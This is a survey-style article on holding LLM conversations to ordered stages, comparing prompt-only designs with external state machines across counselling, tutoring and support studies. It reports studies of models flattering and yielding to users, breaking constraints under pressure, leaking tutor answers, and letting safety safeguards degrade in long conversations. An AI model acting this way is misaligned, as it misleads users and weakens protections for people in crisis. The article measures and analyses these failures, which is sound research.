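# External state machines versus prompt instructions for keeping an LLM conversation in its stage

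## Stages, boundaries and the designs compared

A staged conversation has to go through certain phases in order. A counsellor listens before questioning a belief, a tutor lets the pupil try before showing a solution, and a medical intake interviewer asks about symptoms before naming a specialist. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now hold all these kinds of conversation. A designer can try to keep an LLM to its stages in two basic ways. One is to write every stage and rule into the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives along with the conversation so far, and let the model work out which stage it is in. The other is to store the current stage in a separate program, an external state machine, which changes the stage by explicit rules and gives the model the instructions for that stage.

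*Steering the Compass* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a conversation goes wrong in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment in which clients learn to notice and revise unhelpful patterns of thought. In one transcript, a client voiced a negative belief, and an LLM in the counsellor's role asked in the same reply what evidence supported or challenged the belief and how the client might reframe it. Reframing belongs to a later part of the treatment, and the client had not yet explained what lay behind the belief, so there was little to reframe. In another transcript, the model asked for the client's thought, the feelings that came with it and the behaviour that followed, although the client had already described all three. Wang and colleagues picked both cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often these errors occur.

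### Stages, drift and boundaries

A stage is a named phase of a conversation with its own goal, permitted moves and exit condition. *A Constraint-Driven Conversational Architecture for Staged Task Interaction Using Large Language Models* (Ilagan and Ilagan, 2026) specifies five stages for customer discovery, the work of finding out whether a business idea answers a real need. The goal of the first stage is a written problem statement. The system may ask for clarification or criticise a draft, and the stage ends when the statement is specific enough. The next four stages are forming a hypothesis, planning interviews, gathering evidence and reflecting on it.

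Stage drift occurs when a conversation proceeds as if it were in a different stage from the one the rules put it in. It takes four forms. Skipping leaves a stage out. In a worked example by Ilagan and Ilagan, a user with only a vague problem statement asks for interview questions, and a system that simply wrote them would have skipped the hypothesis. Premature advance keeps the right order but moves on before the exit condition holds, as when the counsellor asked about reframing too soon. Stalling means staying in a stage after its exit condition holds, as when the model asked again for what the client had already told it. Regression means returning to an earlier stage when no rule allows it, as when an intake assistant names a specialist and then goes back to the symptoms.

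Whether a move counts as drift therefore depends on the rules, not on its direction. The therapy chatbot in *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) is designed to go back to suggesting an exercise whenever the user wants another one. The harm drift causes also depends on the setting. In counselling, premature advice can provoke resistance, damage rapport or interrupt the session, according to research cited in *EmoStage* (2025).

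A boundary violation is a narrower fault, in which the system says or does something that the current stage or the user's refusal forbids. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) defines five levels of disclosure for a tutor, from drawing out the pupil's next step to releasing a worked answer with authorisation. The same sentence can be a violation at the first level and good teaching at the last, so a filter that checks only the text cannot tell which it is. Violations and drift overlap, but either can occur without the other. A tutor can give away the answer while everyone agrees on the stage, and a sales agent can press on after a clear no. A conversation can also stall without disclosing anything forbidden.

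### The finite state machine

A finite state machine is a mathematical model of a process that is always in exactly one of a limited number of states. It has five parts, M = (S, Σ, δ, s₀, F). S is the set of states, Σ is the set of possible inputs, s₀ is the start state, and F is the set of final states. The transition function, δ: S × Σ → S, takes the current state and an input and returns one next state.

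A small counselling conversation might have the states Explore, Reframe and Close, with Explore as the start and Close as the only final state. Four inputs are enough:

| Current stage | Client explains the belief | Client words an alternative thought | Client declines to go on | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Reframe | Explore | Close | Explore |
| Reframe | Reframe | Close | Close | Reframe |
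| Close | Close | Close | Close | Close |

These rules prevent some errors in the stored stage. No input leads from Reframe back to Explore, which rules out regression. An alternative thought during exploration leaves the stage at Explore, which rules out skipping. A refusal leads to Close from any stage. Stalling and premature advance remain possible because both depend on when the machine receives the input "client explains the belief". The table also does not control the wording of a reply, so a model can still write a reframing question while the stored stage is Explore.

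The analogy with a textbook state machine is weakest at the inputs. A textbook machine receives symbols from a finite list, but a client types free text, which the state reader, often itself a language model, has to turn into a symbol. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes a system for searching company records. Its transition function is strictly deterministic, but its inputs include user intents inferred from the conversation, which may be wrong. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the input symbol with the whole message history. Its notation covers both a transition function that searches the last message for a word such as "Error" and one that asks an LLM what the next state should be.

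### From separate modules to one generator

Explicit dialogue state is older than LLMs. Ilagan and Ilagan describe the classical design, in which separate modules interpreted the user's words, tracked the state of the dialogue, chose the next move (the policy) and put that move into words. Tutoring software had a similar division. Kadir notes that one part estimated what the pupil knew and another selected the problem or hint.

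These systems kept track of the conversation's stage but conversed stiffly. Elahimanesh and colleagues describe earlier rule-based chatbots for the same therapy as structured but limited in flexibility. LLM chat removed the stiffness by merging the modules into one generator that reads the transcript, implicitly decides which stage the conversation is in, picks a move and words it, all in one stream of text. No separate variable holds the stage, so a programmer cannot inspect or correct it. Finite state machines are now returning as scaffolding around the generator, a trend that *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) traces across several kinds of LLM system.

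### The range of designs

In a prompt-only design, one fixed prompt states all the stages and rules, and the transcript is the only record of where the conversation stands. The prompt may still describe a state machine, but the machine exists only as instructions for the model to follow. *FASTRIC* (2025), for example, specifies a kindergarten tutor with the states Init, EASY and HARD, in which the pupil's command CHANGE moves the tutor from one level to another. Devilee, Yu and colleagues object that such instructions can influence a dialogue but cannot enforce strict rules. In a variant described in *State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs* (2025), a model playing a shopkeeper in a game identifies the previous state from the dialogue and includes it in its reply. This makes the record of the state visible, though the model still writes it, and it greatly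 improved adherence to the intended sequence.

A stage prompt covers only the current stage, and the system swaps it when the stage changes. Stage prompts do not require a state machine. In Wang and colleagues' system, one model call chooses among eight counselling strategies at every turn, and a second writes the reply from the definition of that strategy. The system does not store a current stage between turns, and it has no rules restricting the order of strategies. By contrast, in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a timer in the interface held participants in each of three stages for four minutes, after which they could move on or keep talking, and the server selected the prompt to match the stage. The timer did not depend on the model or on what participants had said.

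Further along the range, a program stores the stage but a model determines when to change it. The chatbot of Elahimanesh and colleagues has twelve states, and for many of them an LLM judge decides whether the user has said enough to move on. The code also sets minimums. For example, the user must send at least two messages about emotions before the conversation can leave that state. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a medical intake system with six states that completed more than 55,000 dialogues in two months. A trained classifier estimates when the system has collected enough information to make a referral. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, is 0.78.

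In the designs furthest from prompt instructions, code decides the transitions. In the architecture of Ilagan and Ilagan, the user or the model may propose a transition, but only the controller can carry it out. The code in these designs often still relies on a model's output. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) uses a deterministic rule-based controller whose inputs come from two classifiers. *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) divides a first CBT session into eleven stages, and code moves to the next stage when a score reaches 0.8 or a turn limit runs out. Two language-processing models compute that score from the client's latest reply.

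"External state machine" can thus mean a simple timer, a threshold on a model's score or an LLM judge with memory. A result for one does not necessarily hold for another. The systems also differ in coupling, meaning whether the stored stage only appears in the prompt, comes with an instruction or blocks actions.

### Why small error rates matter

A system has to keep the conversation in its stage at every turn. If it handles each turn correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all n turns are right is pⁿ. For p = 0.98 and 30 turns, this is about 0.55, so nearly half of such conversations contain at least one error. Over 50 turns, the chance of no errors falls to 0.36. For 95% of 30-turn conversations to be error-free, p would have to be about 0.9983, or one mistake in roughly 585 turns.

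Errors are not fully independent. Some users push harder than others, so errors cluster in fewer conversations and more conversations are error-free than the formula predicts. The number of turns spent in the wrong stage also depends on whether the system recovers after a mistake. At p = 0.98, a system that recovers on the next turn spends an average of 0.6 of 30 turns in the wrong stage, while one that never recovers from its first mistake spends about 7.7.

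In a prompt-only design, the model infers its stage from the transcript alone, so a mistaken turn can affect later ones. An external machine can also carry an error forward, since a misread message can change the stored stage and the new value persists. In the three-stage example above, the ban on regression makes this worse, because a client whom the state reader wrongly moves to Reframe cannot return to Explore.

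### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure the effect of the state machine, an experiment has to hold fixed the model, the rules, the users and the information the model receives. Wu and colleagues show how much the rules alone can matter, though their task was writing database queries, not talking to a person. With GPT-3.5, a single prompt with worked examples solved 50.7% of the problems and the state machine solved 63.7%. Rewriting the prompt to follow much the same workflow as the machine raised its result to 57.7%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from a better procedure, not from storing the state outside the model. With GPT-4, the same rewriting lowered the prompt's result from 60.2% to 57.9%, while the state machine reached 69.3%, so a finding about prompts for one model may not hold for another.

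Comparisons of conversations seldom separate these factors. In a test with 20 simulated clients, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a much smaller model that they had trained on counselling dialogues and guided with strategies. The smaller model scored higher, but the two systems differed in model, training and design. Elahimanesh and colleagues used the same model for both groups and merged the stage prompts into a single prompt for the comparison group. However, their state-machine version also had a long-term memory and chose exercises to suit the user, while the single-prompt version followed a static schedule.

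Zhang and colleagues compared the two designs using the same eleven stages, with gpt-4o-mini as every counsellor and simulated client. One counsellor received the full protocol in its prompt, while the other received stage prompts from an external controller. On a scale from 0 to 1 for meeting the stage goals, the full-protocol counsellor scored 0.48 with anxious clients and 0.38 with depressed clients. The counsellor with the controller scored 0.78 and 0.77, respectively.

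The gap is large, but the test favoured the controller, which decided when to change stages using the same score that graded the sessions. The full-protocol sessions had a limit of 50 counsellor turns and averaged exactly 50, so none finished early. The controller's stage limits add up to 67 turns, and its sessions averaged 64.5 and 66, so most stages must have run to their limit or close to it. This casts doubt on how often the clients' progress triggered a change of stage.

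Two other design choices make the result harder to interpret. Code prevented the full-protocol model's recorded stage from moving backwards or advancing more than one step at a time, so the record could not show skipping or regression even if they occurred in the dialogue. The simulated clients were also given the name of the current stage, which a real client would not know.

Kadir avoids many of these problems by collecting 599 draft replies from a tutor model once and passing the same drafts through different release checks, so any difference in what reaches the pupil must come from the check. The method suits a single decision at the end of a turn, but it cannot compare whole conversations, because when two designs give different replies, users answer differently and the transcripts diverge.

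## How a model loses the stage when the transcript is its only record

In a prompt-only design, the model has to infer its stage from the transcript. A rule can be in that transcript word for word and still have no effect on the reply, because the model does not execute its context line by line as a program would. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token a mechanism called attention assigns a weight to every earlier position in the text. The weights add up to one, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the others.

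Several outdated mentions of a stage can together outweigh the current one, even though the current one is still in view. If passage i receives the score sᵢ, its share of the attention is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all passages. Suppose a transcript names the stage as Explore in four places and as Reframe, the current stage, in one. If all five scores are equal, Reframe receives a fifth of the attention. To receive half, its score must exceed each Explore score by ln 4, or about 1.39. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that outdated values can outweigh the current one in this way in a simplified one-layer model. Real models have many layers, so the arithmetic illustrates the mechanism but does not predict error rates.

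### What eight models retain and what they use

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) examined the internal workings of eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They ran the models on two collections of service dialogues, MultiWOZ and SGD, in which users look for things like hotels and restaurants. In the main task, the model reads the conversation and writes a database query made up of slots, which are named fields such as price range or area, and their values, such as "cheap" or "north".

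The researchers mainly used probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations at one position in the text and predict a fact about the conversation. If a probe predicts well on dialogues it has not seen, the activations at that position contain the fact in an easily readable form. At the place where the user had stated a value, probes recovered it with an accuracy of 0.961 to 0.993, depending on the model. At the last position before the model began its query, three turns later, accuracy was only 0.182 to 0.313. Probes at that same position still identified the topic with F1 scores of 0.926 to 0.976 and the slots in use with scores of 0.752 to 0.808. Just before it writes the query, then, the model has something like an outline of the request at that position, while most of the values remain at earlier positions in the conversation.

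A probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, Dokme and Heck masked the words in which the user had stated a value, so that later positions could not attend to them. The share of correct values fell from 0.473–0.605 to 0.202–0.239. Masking other passages of the same length changed the share by at most 0.007.

From these tests Dokme and Heck derive three steps, which they call append, select and deploy.

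Append means that new information is added to the old without replacing it. When a user changed a value, probes could still read the old value where the user first mentioned it (accuracy 0.868 to 0.898) and the new value where the user introduced it (0.885 to 0.941). This follows from the architecture, in which later text cannot alter what the model computed at earlier positions.

The model must therefore select the value that now applies. A probe at the final position scored only 0.510 to 0.591 at identifying which of two values was current, where guessing gives 0.5. Larger models tended to choose correctly more often. On pairs of dialogues that differed only in a closing cue, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got both dialogues right in 2.7% of pairs, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 72.1%. Replaced values also kept influencing the models' behaviour. Masking a value's mention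 reduced the model's preference for that value by an average of 14.66 units of log-probability while the value was current, and by 6.31 after the user had replaced it. Right after a change, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four of them showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old one.

Finally, in the deploy step, the selection has to reach the action. The small Qwen model left 687 of the users' constraints out of its queries. In 197 of these cases, the deployment failures, the measurements indicated that the slot was active and no wrong value was ahead. In 230 the slot was only weakly represented, in 38 a wrong value was ahead, and 222 were unclear. The researchers then added just the name of the missing slot to the query and let the model fill in the value. This repaired 93.4% of the deployment failures but only 13.2% of the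 cases with a wrong value. For a small Llama model, the rates were lower, at 48.6% and 3.6%, but deployment failures were still repaired more often.

These findings led to a controller that edits the model's draft query. A probe estimates which slots belong in the query, and code fills in missing values from the user's latest explicit statement. Across five models and 1,000 simulated goals per model, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 0.318 to 0.621, and task success rose from 0.272 to 0.371. Queries built from the true state raised success to only 0.423, so the controller achieved about two-thirds of the gain possible from better queries.

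The researchers also had the same models write out the complete state before each query, as a prompted state reader does. Without examples, this raised exact accuracy only to 0.353 and caused errors on about half of the queries that the model would otherwise have got right, compared with 3.5% for the controller. However, the controller needs labelled training data and access to the model's activations, which commercial services generally do not offer. The controller's gain in exact accuracy was smaller, at 0.158, on dialogues written by people.

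### From slot values to stages

Dokme and Heck studied slot values, so applying their results to stages is an inference. A user states a slot value such as "north" at some point, but often nobody names the stage, and the model has to derive it from what has happened so far and the exit conditions. But a conversation with five stages in a fixed order gives the model fewer possibilities to confuse.

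Guo and colleagues tested this kind of derivation on more recent models, though with logs instead of conversations. Each log recorded 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software release process, and the model had to report the current contents of one position. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Claude's 22 failures were due to a limit on output length. When given a snapshot of the current state, both models answered all 40 correctly. This is good evidence for storing state outside the model when the history is long and every step depends on earlier ones, but few counselling sessions are like that. Guo and colleagues also ran a less demanding test, in which users revised the constraints on a purchase or a schedule, and four reasoning models chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases.

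*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests a closer match to a stage change, the "function switch", in which the user moves to a new task and some details from the old one still apply. The paper turned single-message problems into conversations that ended with the original question, so the original answer key still worked. GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of school mathematics problems given in a single message, 97.0% when the user revised two details along the way, 87.5% after two function switches, and 80.5% when the conversation combined two switches, two revisions and two late additions. On coding problems, the full combination lowered its score less, from 86% to 80%.

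Tack and colleagues also tested separately whether a model can identify the current request (selection) and whether it acts on it (deployment). After each turn they asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches, so tracking the change was a large part of the difficulty. In another test, they restated the correct current request to GPT-5.5 at every turn. Its accuracy on database questions with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message, so the model did not always act on the current request even when told what it was. The scripted users introduced each switch with a phrase such as "Now let's think about this", which is a clearer signal than most clients give when they are ready to move on.

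### Rule-following over many turns

Early tests of multi-turn behaviour were short. MT-Bench (2023) had two turns, and its successors in 2024 and early 2025 mostly had about ten. In the best-known result of that period, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that 15 models did 39% worse on average when a task's requirements arrived over several messages instead of all at once, according to the summary in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025). The main cause was that models guessed at missing information and attempted a final answer too early. In a staged conversation, this would mean advancing to the next stage prematurely.

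The model's own replies add to the problem. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes cases in which a detail the model invented in one turn carried over into later turns and led to a wrong answer. A counselling model that asks a reframing question too soon may go wrong in a similar way, because the question stays in the transcript and can look like evidence that reframing has begun.

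*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), the longest of the recent tests, ran 50-turn conversations with 11 models and checked at every turn whether the reply obeyed rules about form and style, such as avoiding pronouns. With one rule, set at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% from the first turn to the last. It fell by 38% with three rules set at the start, and by 63% when rules were added one after another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with one rule and 40% as rules accumulated. When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, though it then often fell faster than before. The recovery is encouraging for stage prompts, because they also replace one set of instructions with another. An LLM judge scored the replies, and in a check it wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant ones, which affects the level of accuracy more than the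 trend.

Other studies find that most of the loss comes early and that scores then level off. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question, 64.3 on the first follow-up and 59.0 on the second, then stayed near 60, while a Llama model declined at every turn. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up, with most of the loss at the first follow-up. Neither result isolates the effect of conversation length, because patients' follow-up questions may be harder than their opening ones, and the judge in *ToolTurns* could not see the tool results from earlier requests.

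Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer a theory of the plateau. They measured the difference, D, between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model, and described its change from one turn to the next as ΔD = a + bD. When b is negative, large differences tend to shrink, and D settles around −a/b. D did settle for the three open-weight models they tested, and reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. However, a negative b is weak evidence for a corrective force, because any noisy quantity that fluctuates around an average produces a negative b. D also measures how much a model differs from GPT-4.1, not whether it breaks rules.

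These experiments lasted around ten turns at most, so they could have missed the slow decline that Canaverde and colleagues saw over 50 turns. Even if the error rate per turn does plateau, errors continue, and a small steady rate adds up over a long staged conversation.

How well a model answers single questions does not predict how well it holds up over a conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that all five of its models did worse when information arrived in pieces, but ranking them by how much they declined gave a different order from ranking them by their performance on complete questions. A designer therefore has to test a model in conversations as long as those it will be used for.

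### Safeguards in long conversations

Some of the most direct evidence about boundaries comes from developers. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened.

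A week later the company began routing some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In October it updated the default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses.

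OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes that address the weakness more directly. OpenAI trained the model to notice risk that builds up over a conversation and introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes the notes, and they remain available in later conversations for a limited time. In the company's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the absolute rates, we cannot tell how many failures remain. The summaries are a simple form of external state that gives the model information but does not block a reply.

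In tests Anthropic published in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and its successor, Opus 4.5, to 98.6%. In multi-turn conversations, the rates were 56% and 86%. The multi-turn tests also checked more things, including whether the model asked clarifying questions, so length alone does not explain the gap. Anthropic also had both models take over real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them and Opus 4.1 in 36%. A model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes recovery harder. The difference between the two versions suggests that newer models can resist this tendency much better.

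### Recency, competing goals and learned agreement

Studies of changing information show that models often use older text when they should use newer text. One common explanation for drift, that the model favours the latest text and so the rules at the top of the prompt lose influence, is therefore at best incomplete. When Guo and colleagues repeatedly changed a variable's value, 331 of 333 errors by a small Qwen model were earlier values of the same variable. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, old entries interfered with new ones more than new entries did with old ones. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that wrong answers come from further back as updates accumulate. In a staged conversation, such errors would look like staying in a stage too long or returning to an earlier one.

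A remark's position in the transcript can still matter. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of a remark that an old preference no longer applied. When they moved it closer to the question, the small Qwen model's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave none in either position. A client's passing reference to an earlier stage might therefore mislead a weak model but not a stronger one.

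Competing goals explain a different group of failures. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models by giving them research briefs with hard constraints, then pressing them over six turns to make their proposals more novel or elaborate. When asked, the models restated the constraints with 97.3% accuracy, and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the available context, so forgetting cannot be the cause. Yet in 93.4% of its runs, Llama-3.3-70B stretched or broke a constraint that it could restate, and GPT-5.4 did so in 7.9%. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%, so the ranking of the best model is more reliable than the rates. Human raters checked a sample and found a violation in 7.7% of single-message proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

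*IHDec* (2026) also supports this. Its baseline model followed system instructions least well in multi-turn conversations where the user contradicted them twice. Drift can also occur without conflict. In tests by Canaverde and colleagues, adherence declined although users asked everyday questions that did not challenge the rules.

Training that rewards agreement could make a model give way to the user even when the rule is clear. In *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 94% of the failures occurred after the first reply. Some of this is expected, because a model cannot yield to pressure before the user applies any. Earlier research summarised in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) found that once a model has yielded, it often keeps agreeing in later turns. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), 16 models wrote replies within real conversations. Claude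 Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in longer conversations, partly because of flattery. The newer Opus 5.5 ranked fourth on opening messages and fifth in longer conversations, so a large drop is not inevitable.

The best evidence that training matters is Anthropic's comparison of its own models. When they took over older conversations that might have contained sycophantic replies, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and the larger Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference to training. It had emphasised pushback in Haiku, which some testers found could feel excessive, and reduced it in Opus. Learned agreement cannot explain the errors in the warehouse logs, where there was no user to please, but it is a plausible cause of premature advance and boundary violations, such as a tutor giving the solution to a pupil who keeps asking.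 Storing the correct stage outside the model would not by itself prevent that.

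## How far prompts, reminders and training can hold a stage

A prompt can be enough to hold a short procedure whose transitions have clear signals. The best evidence is *FASTRIC*, which uses the kindergarten arithmetic tutor described earlier. Wen-Long Jin wrote the same three-state machine into the prompt at four levels of explicitness. At level 1, the prompt only tells the tutor to offer EASY or HARD, ask one question and then offer MORE or CHANGE. Level 2 numbers the steps and fixes the wording of the feedback. Level 3 gives the EASY and HARD states separate blocks, with instructions to stay in one block or jump to the other. Level 4 adds waiting steps, words such as "MUST" and a list of critical rules, including one to repeat the options after any command other than MORE or CHANGE.

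Jin ran each prompt 20 times on three models with a fixed 21-turn script. In it, the pupil answers questions, asks for more, changes level twice and gives two unclear replies, "yes" and "what". A run's score is the share of the 21 turns completed before the tutor's first violation.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
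| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

DeepSeek's 60 runs at levels 2 to 4 contained no violations, although 60 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5% per conversation. ChatGPT-5 did well at level 3 but averaged only 0.39 at level 4, because it rejected the pupil's "more" when the prompt spelled the command "MORE". A run that ends there scores 6/21, or 0.29, so the low average does not mean that the tutor would have mishandled the rest of the conversation. Phi4 is a much smaller model, and its scores varied widely between runs of the same prompt.

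Jin concludes that each model has its own best level of explicitness. However, the four prompts differ in content as well as explicitness. To score well, the tutor had to assess every answer and repeat the options after an unclear reply. The level 1 prompt contains neither rule, and only the level 4 prompt contains the rule about repeating the options. Some of the improvement after level 1 may therefore have come from adding missing rules rather than from greater explicitness. The test is also small, covering one procedure and 11 tutor turns, and the pupil announces each transition in a single word.

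In *Conversation Routines*, Robino (2025) similarly writes larger workflows into the prompt. A prompt for selling train tickets lists the steps in an indented outline: find the stations, collect the journey details, confirm. It includes IF and ELSE branches, loops limited to three attempts per detail, and points where the user must confirm. For critical confirmations, the prompt tells the model to accept only yes or no and pass the answer to a function in the program. This gives code a small role, but the model still decides whether to call the function.

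Writing the procedure in the prompt lets people who know the work, but not programming, edit it, and lets the model follow a digression without reaching a dead end. Robino showed that the method is feasible by building two prototypes with GPT-4o-mini, but did not measure how often they kept to the workflow.

### Whole-procedure prompts against orchestration

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence for prompting. It compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 given a complete flowchart in its prompt with the same model under LangGraph, a widely used framework for running LLM workflows step by step. Under LangGraph, the model received instructions for the current step only, and a separate model call chose the next step wherever the flowchart branched. The flowcharts for travel booking and Zoom technical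 support had 14 steps each, and the one for insurance claims had 55. The researchers simulated 200 conversations per flowchart with each design.

The whole-procedure prompt failed, meaning it scored 3 or less out of 5 for task success, in 11.5% of travel conversations, compared with 24% under LangGraph. The rates were 0.5% and 9% for Zoom conversations, and 5% and 17% for insurance conversations. Claude was also the judge, and it scored the whole-procedure prompt higher in all 15 comparisons (five criteria for each flowchart). Because Claude might score text that Claude wrote freely more highly, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score the same conversations. Its scores were significantly higher for the whole-procedure prompt in 11 comparisons and for LangGraph in none.

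Many of LangGraph's failures were cases of stage drift caused by the orchestration itself. In travel booking, conversations jumped to the end before the user's needs were met, or went back and forth between assessing the request and collecting details. In insurance, a wrong choice at one branch led to the wrong questions later. Dennis and colleagues argue that a model that sees one step at a time loses track of the whole conversation, and that each routing call can introduce another error.

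The paper's examples support this explanation only weakly. In one, the orchestrated agent took a budget of €2,600 as the total for four travellers, which the paper attributes to information lost between steps. But in the published excerpt, the user had not yet said that the budget was per person. In another, both agents faced the same scenario and suggested checking the same microphone permission. One simulated user found it switched off, which solved the problem, while the other reported that it was already on. Over 200 conversations such differences should mostly average out, so the examples cast more doubt on the explanation than on the overall result.

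In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with cheaper models. Their system, built at the bank BMO, turns a written policy into a graph of small tasks. For each task, the model sees only the relevant part of the policy and returns its result in a fixed format, and code then selects the next task. They compared it with a single agent that had the whole policy and managed its own progress, using five workflows, including customer service in retail and telecoms, and up to four models. The graph system did better in all 18 comparisons. The share of cases it solved correctly in all three attempts was 7.5 to 66 percentage points higher than the single agent's.

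The team also tested the design on two workflows with one part removed at a time. In one variant, the model could choose any task in the graph next. In the other, code still chose the next task, but the model received the whole policy at every step. The table shows the percentage of cases solved in all three attempts.

| Workflow and model | Single agent, whole policy | Graph, model chooses next task | Graph, whole policy at every step | Complete system |
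|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5 | 45.0 | 70.0 | 92.5 |
| Telecoms, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 72.5 |
| Bank disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0 | 84.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Bank disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 90.0 |

For Haiku, most of the benefit disappeared if the model had to choose the next task, even with a narrow prompt, or had to find the relevant rule in the whole policy, even with reliable routing. This may partly explain the result with LangGraph, where a model call also chose the next step. However, LangGraph offered only the permitted next steps, while Luo's variant allowed a jump to any task. The studies also used models of different strength and measured success differently. Neither tested a leading model with code controlling the transitions, which is the comparison a designer would most like to see.

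The length of the procedure also affected the results. On the longest bank disputes, the single agent completed 46% to 70% of the required operations, depending on the model, but made at least one error in every case. The complete system finished without an error in 70% to 91% of attempts. Luo and colleagues did not measure how much work it takes to build and maintain the graph, and an error in the graph would be repeated in every case.

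A customer-support benchmark suggests that external control helps more when a conversation doesn't go to plan. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra et al., 2026) compared a static prompt containing the whole procedure with a dynamic one that code replaced after each step, using 703 simulated conversations. An agent scored zero if it omitted, added or misplaced a call to a software tool. Otherwise, its score was the share of details it had entered correctly. When the user supplied everything and the tools worked, GPT-4o scored 0.871 with the static prompt and 0.873 with the dynamic one. When a tool failed, it scored 0.511 with the static prompt and 0.857 with the dynamic one, and when the user withheld a required detail, 0.309 and 0.530. With the static prompt, agents often carried on without something they needed.

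The dynamic design also limited the agent to the current step's tools, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of a shorter prompt from that of blocking actions. It scores tool calls, not what the agent says to the user. The models date from 2024, and the researchers work for Observe.AI, which uses the dynamic design in its own products. Still, the near tie shows that a static prompt can match external control on the expected path.

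### Reminders that wear off

A simpler remedy keeps the single prompt and repeats part of it during the conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, in which four models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) talking to a friend about school. Four LLM judges rated 18 symptoms in the student's messages, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the models had largely stopped playing the assigned character by the end.

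Repeating the full description slowed the later part of this decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. Sending reminders only when the ratings showed drift worked no better overall than a fixed schedule. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply, and its effect was similarly brief. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals with a repeated description and fell by 5.2 over intervals without one. Some of that fall came from the start of the conversation, before any reminder, but the pattern suggests that an instruction works best while it is in view, as a stage prompt is at every turn.

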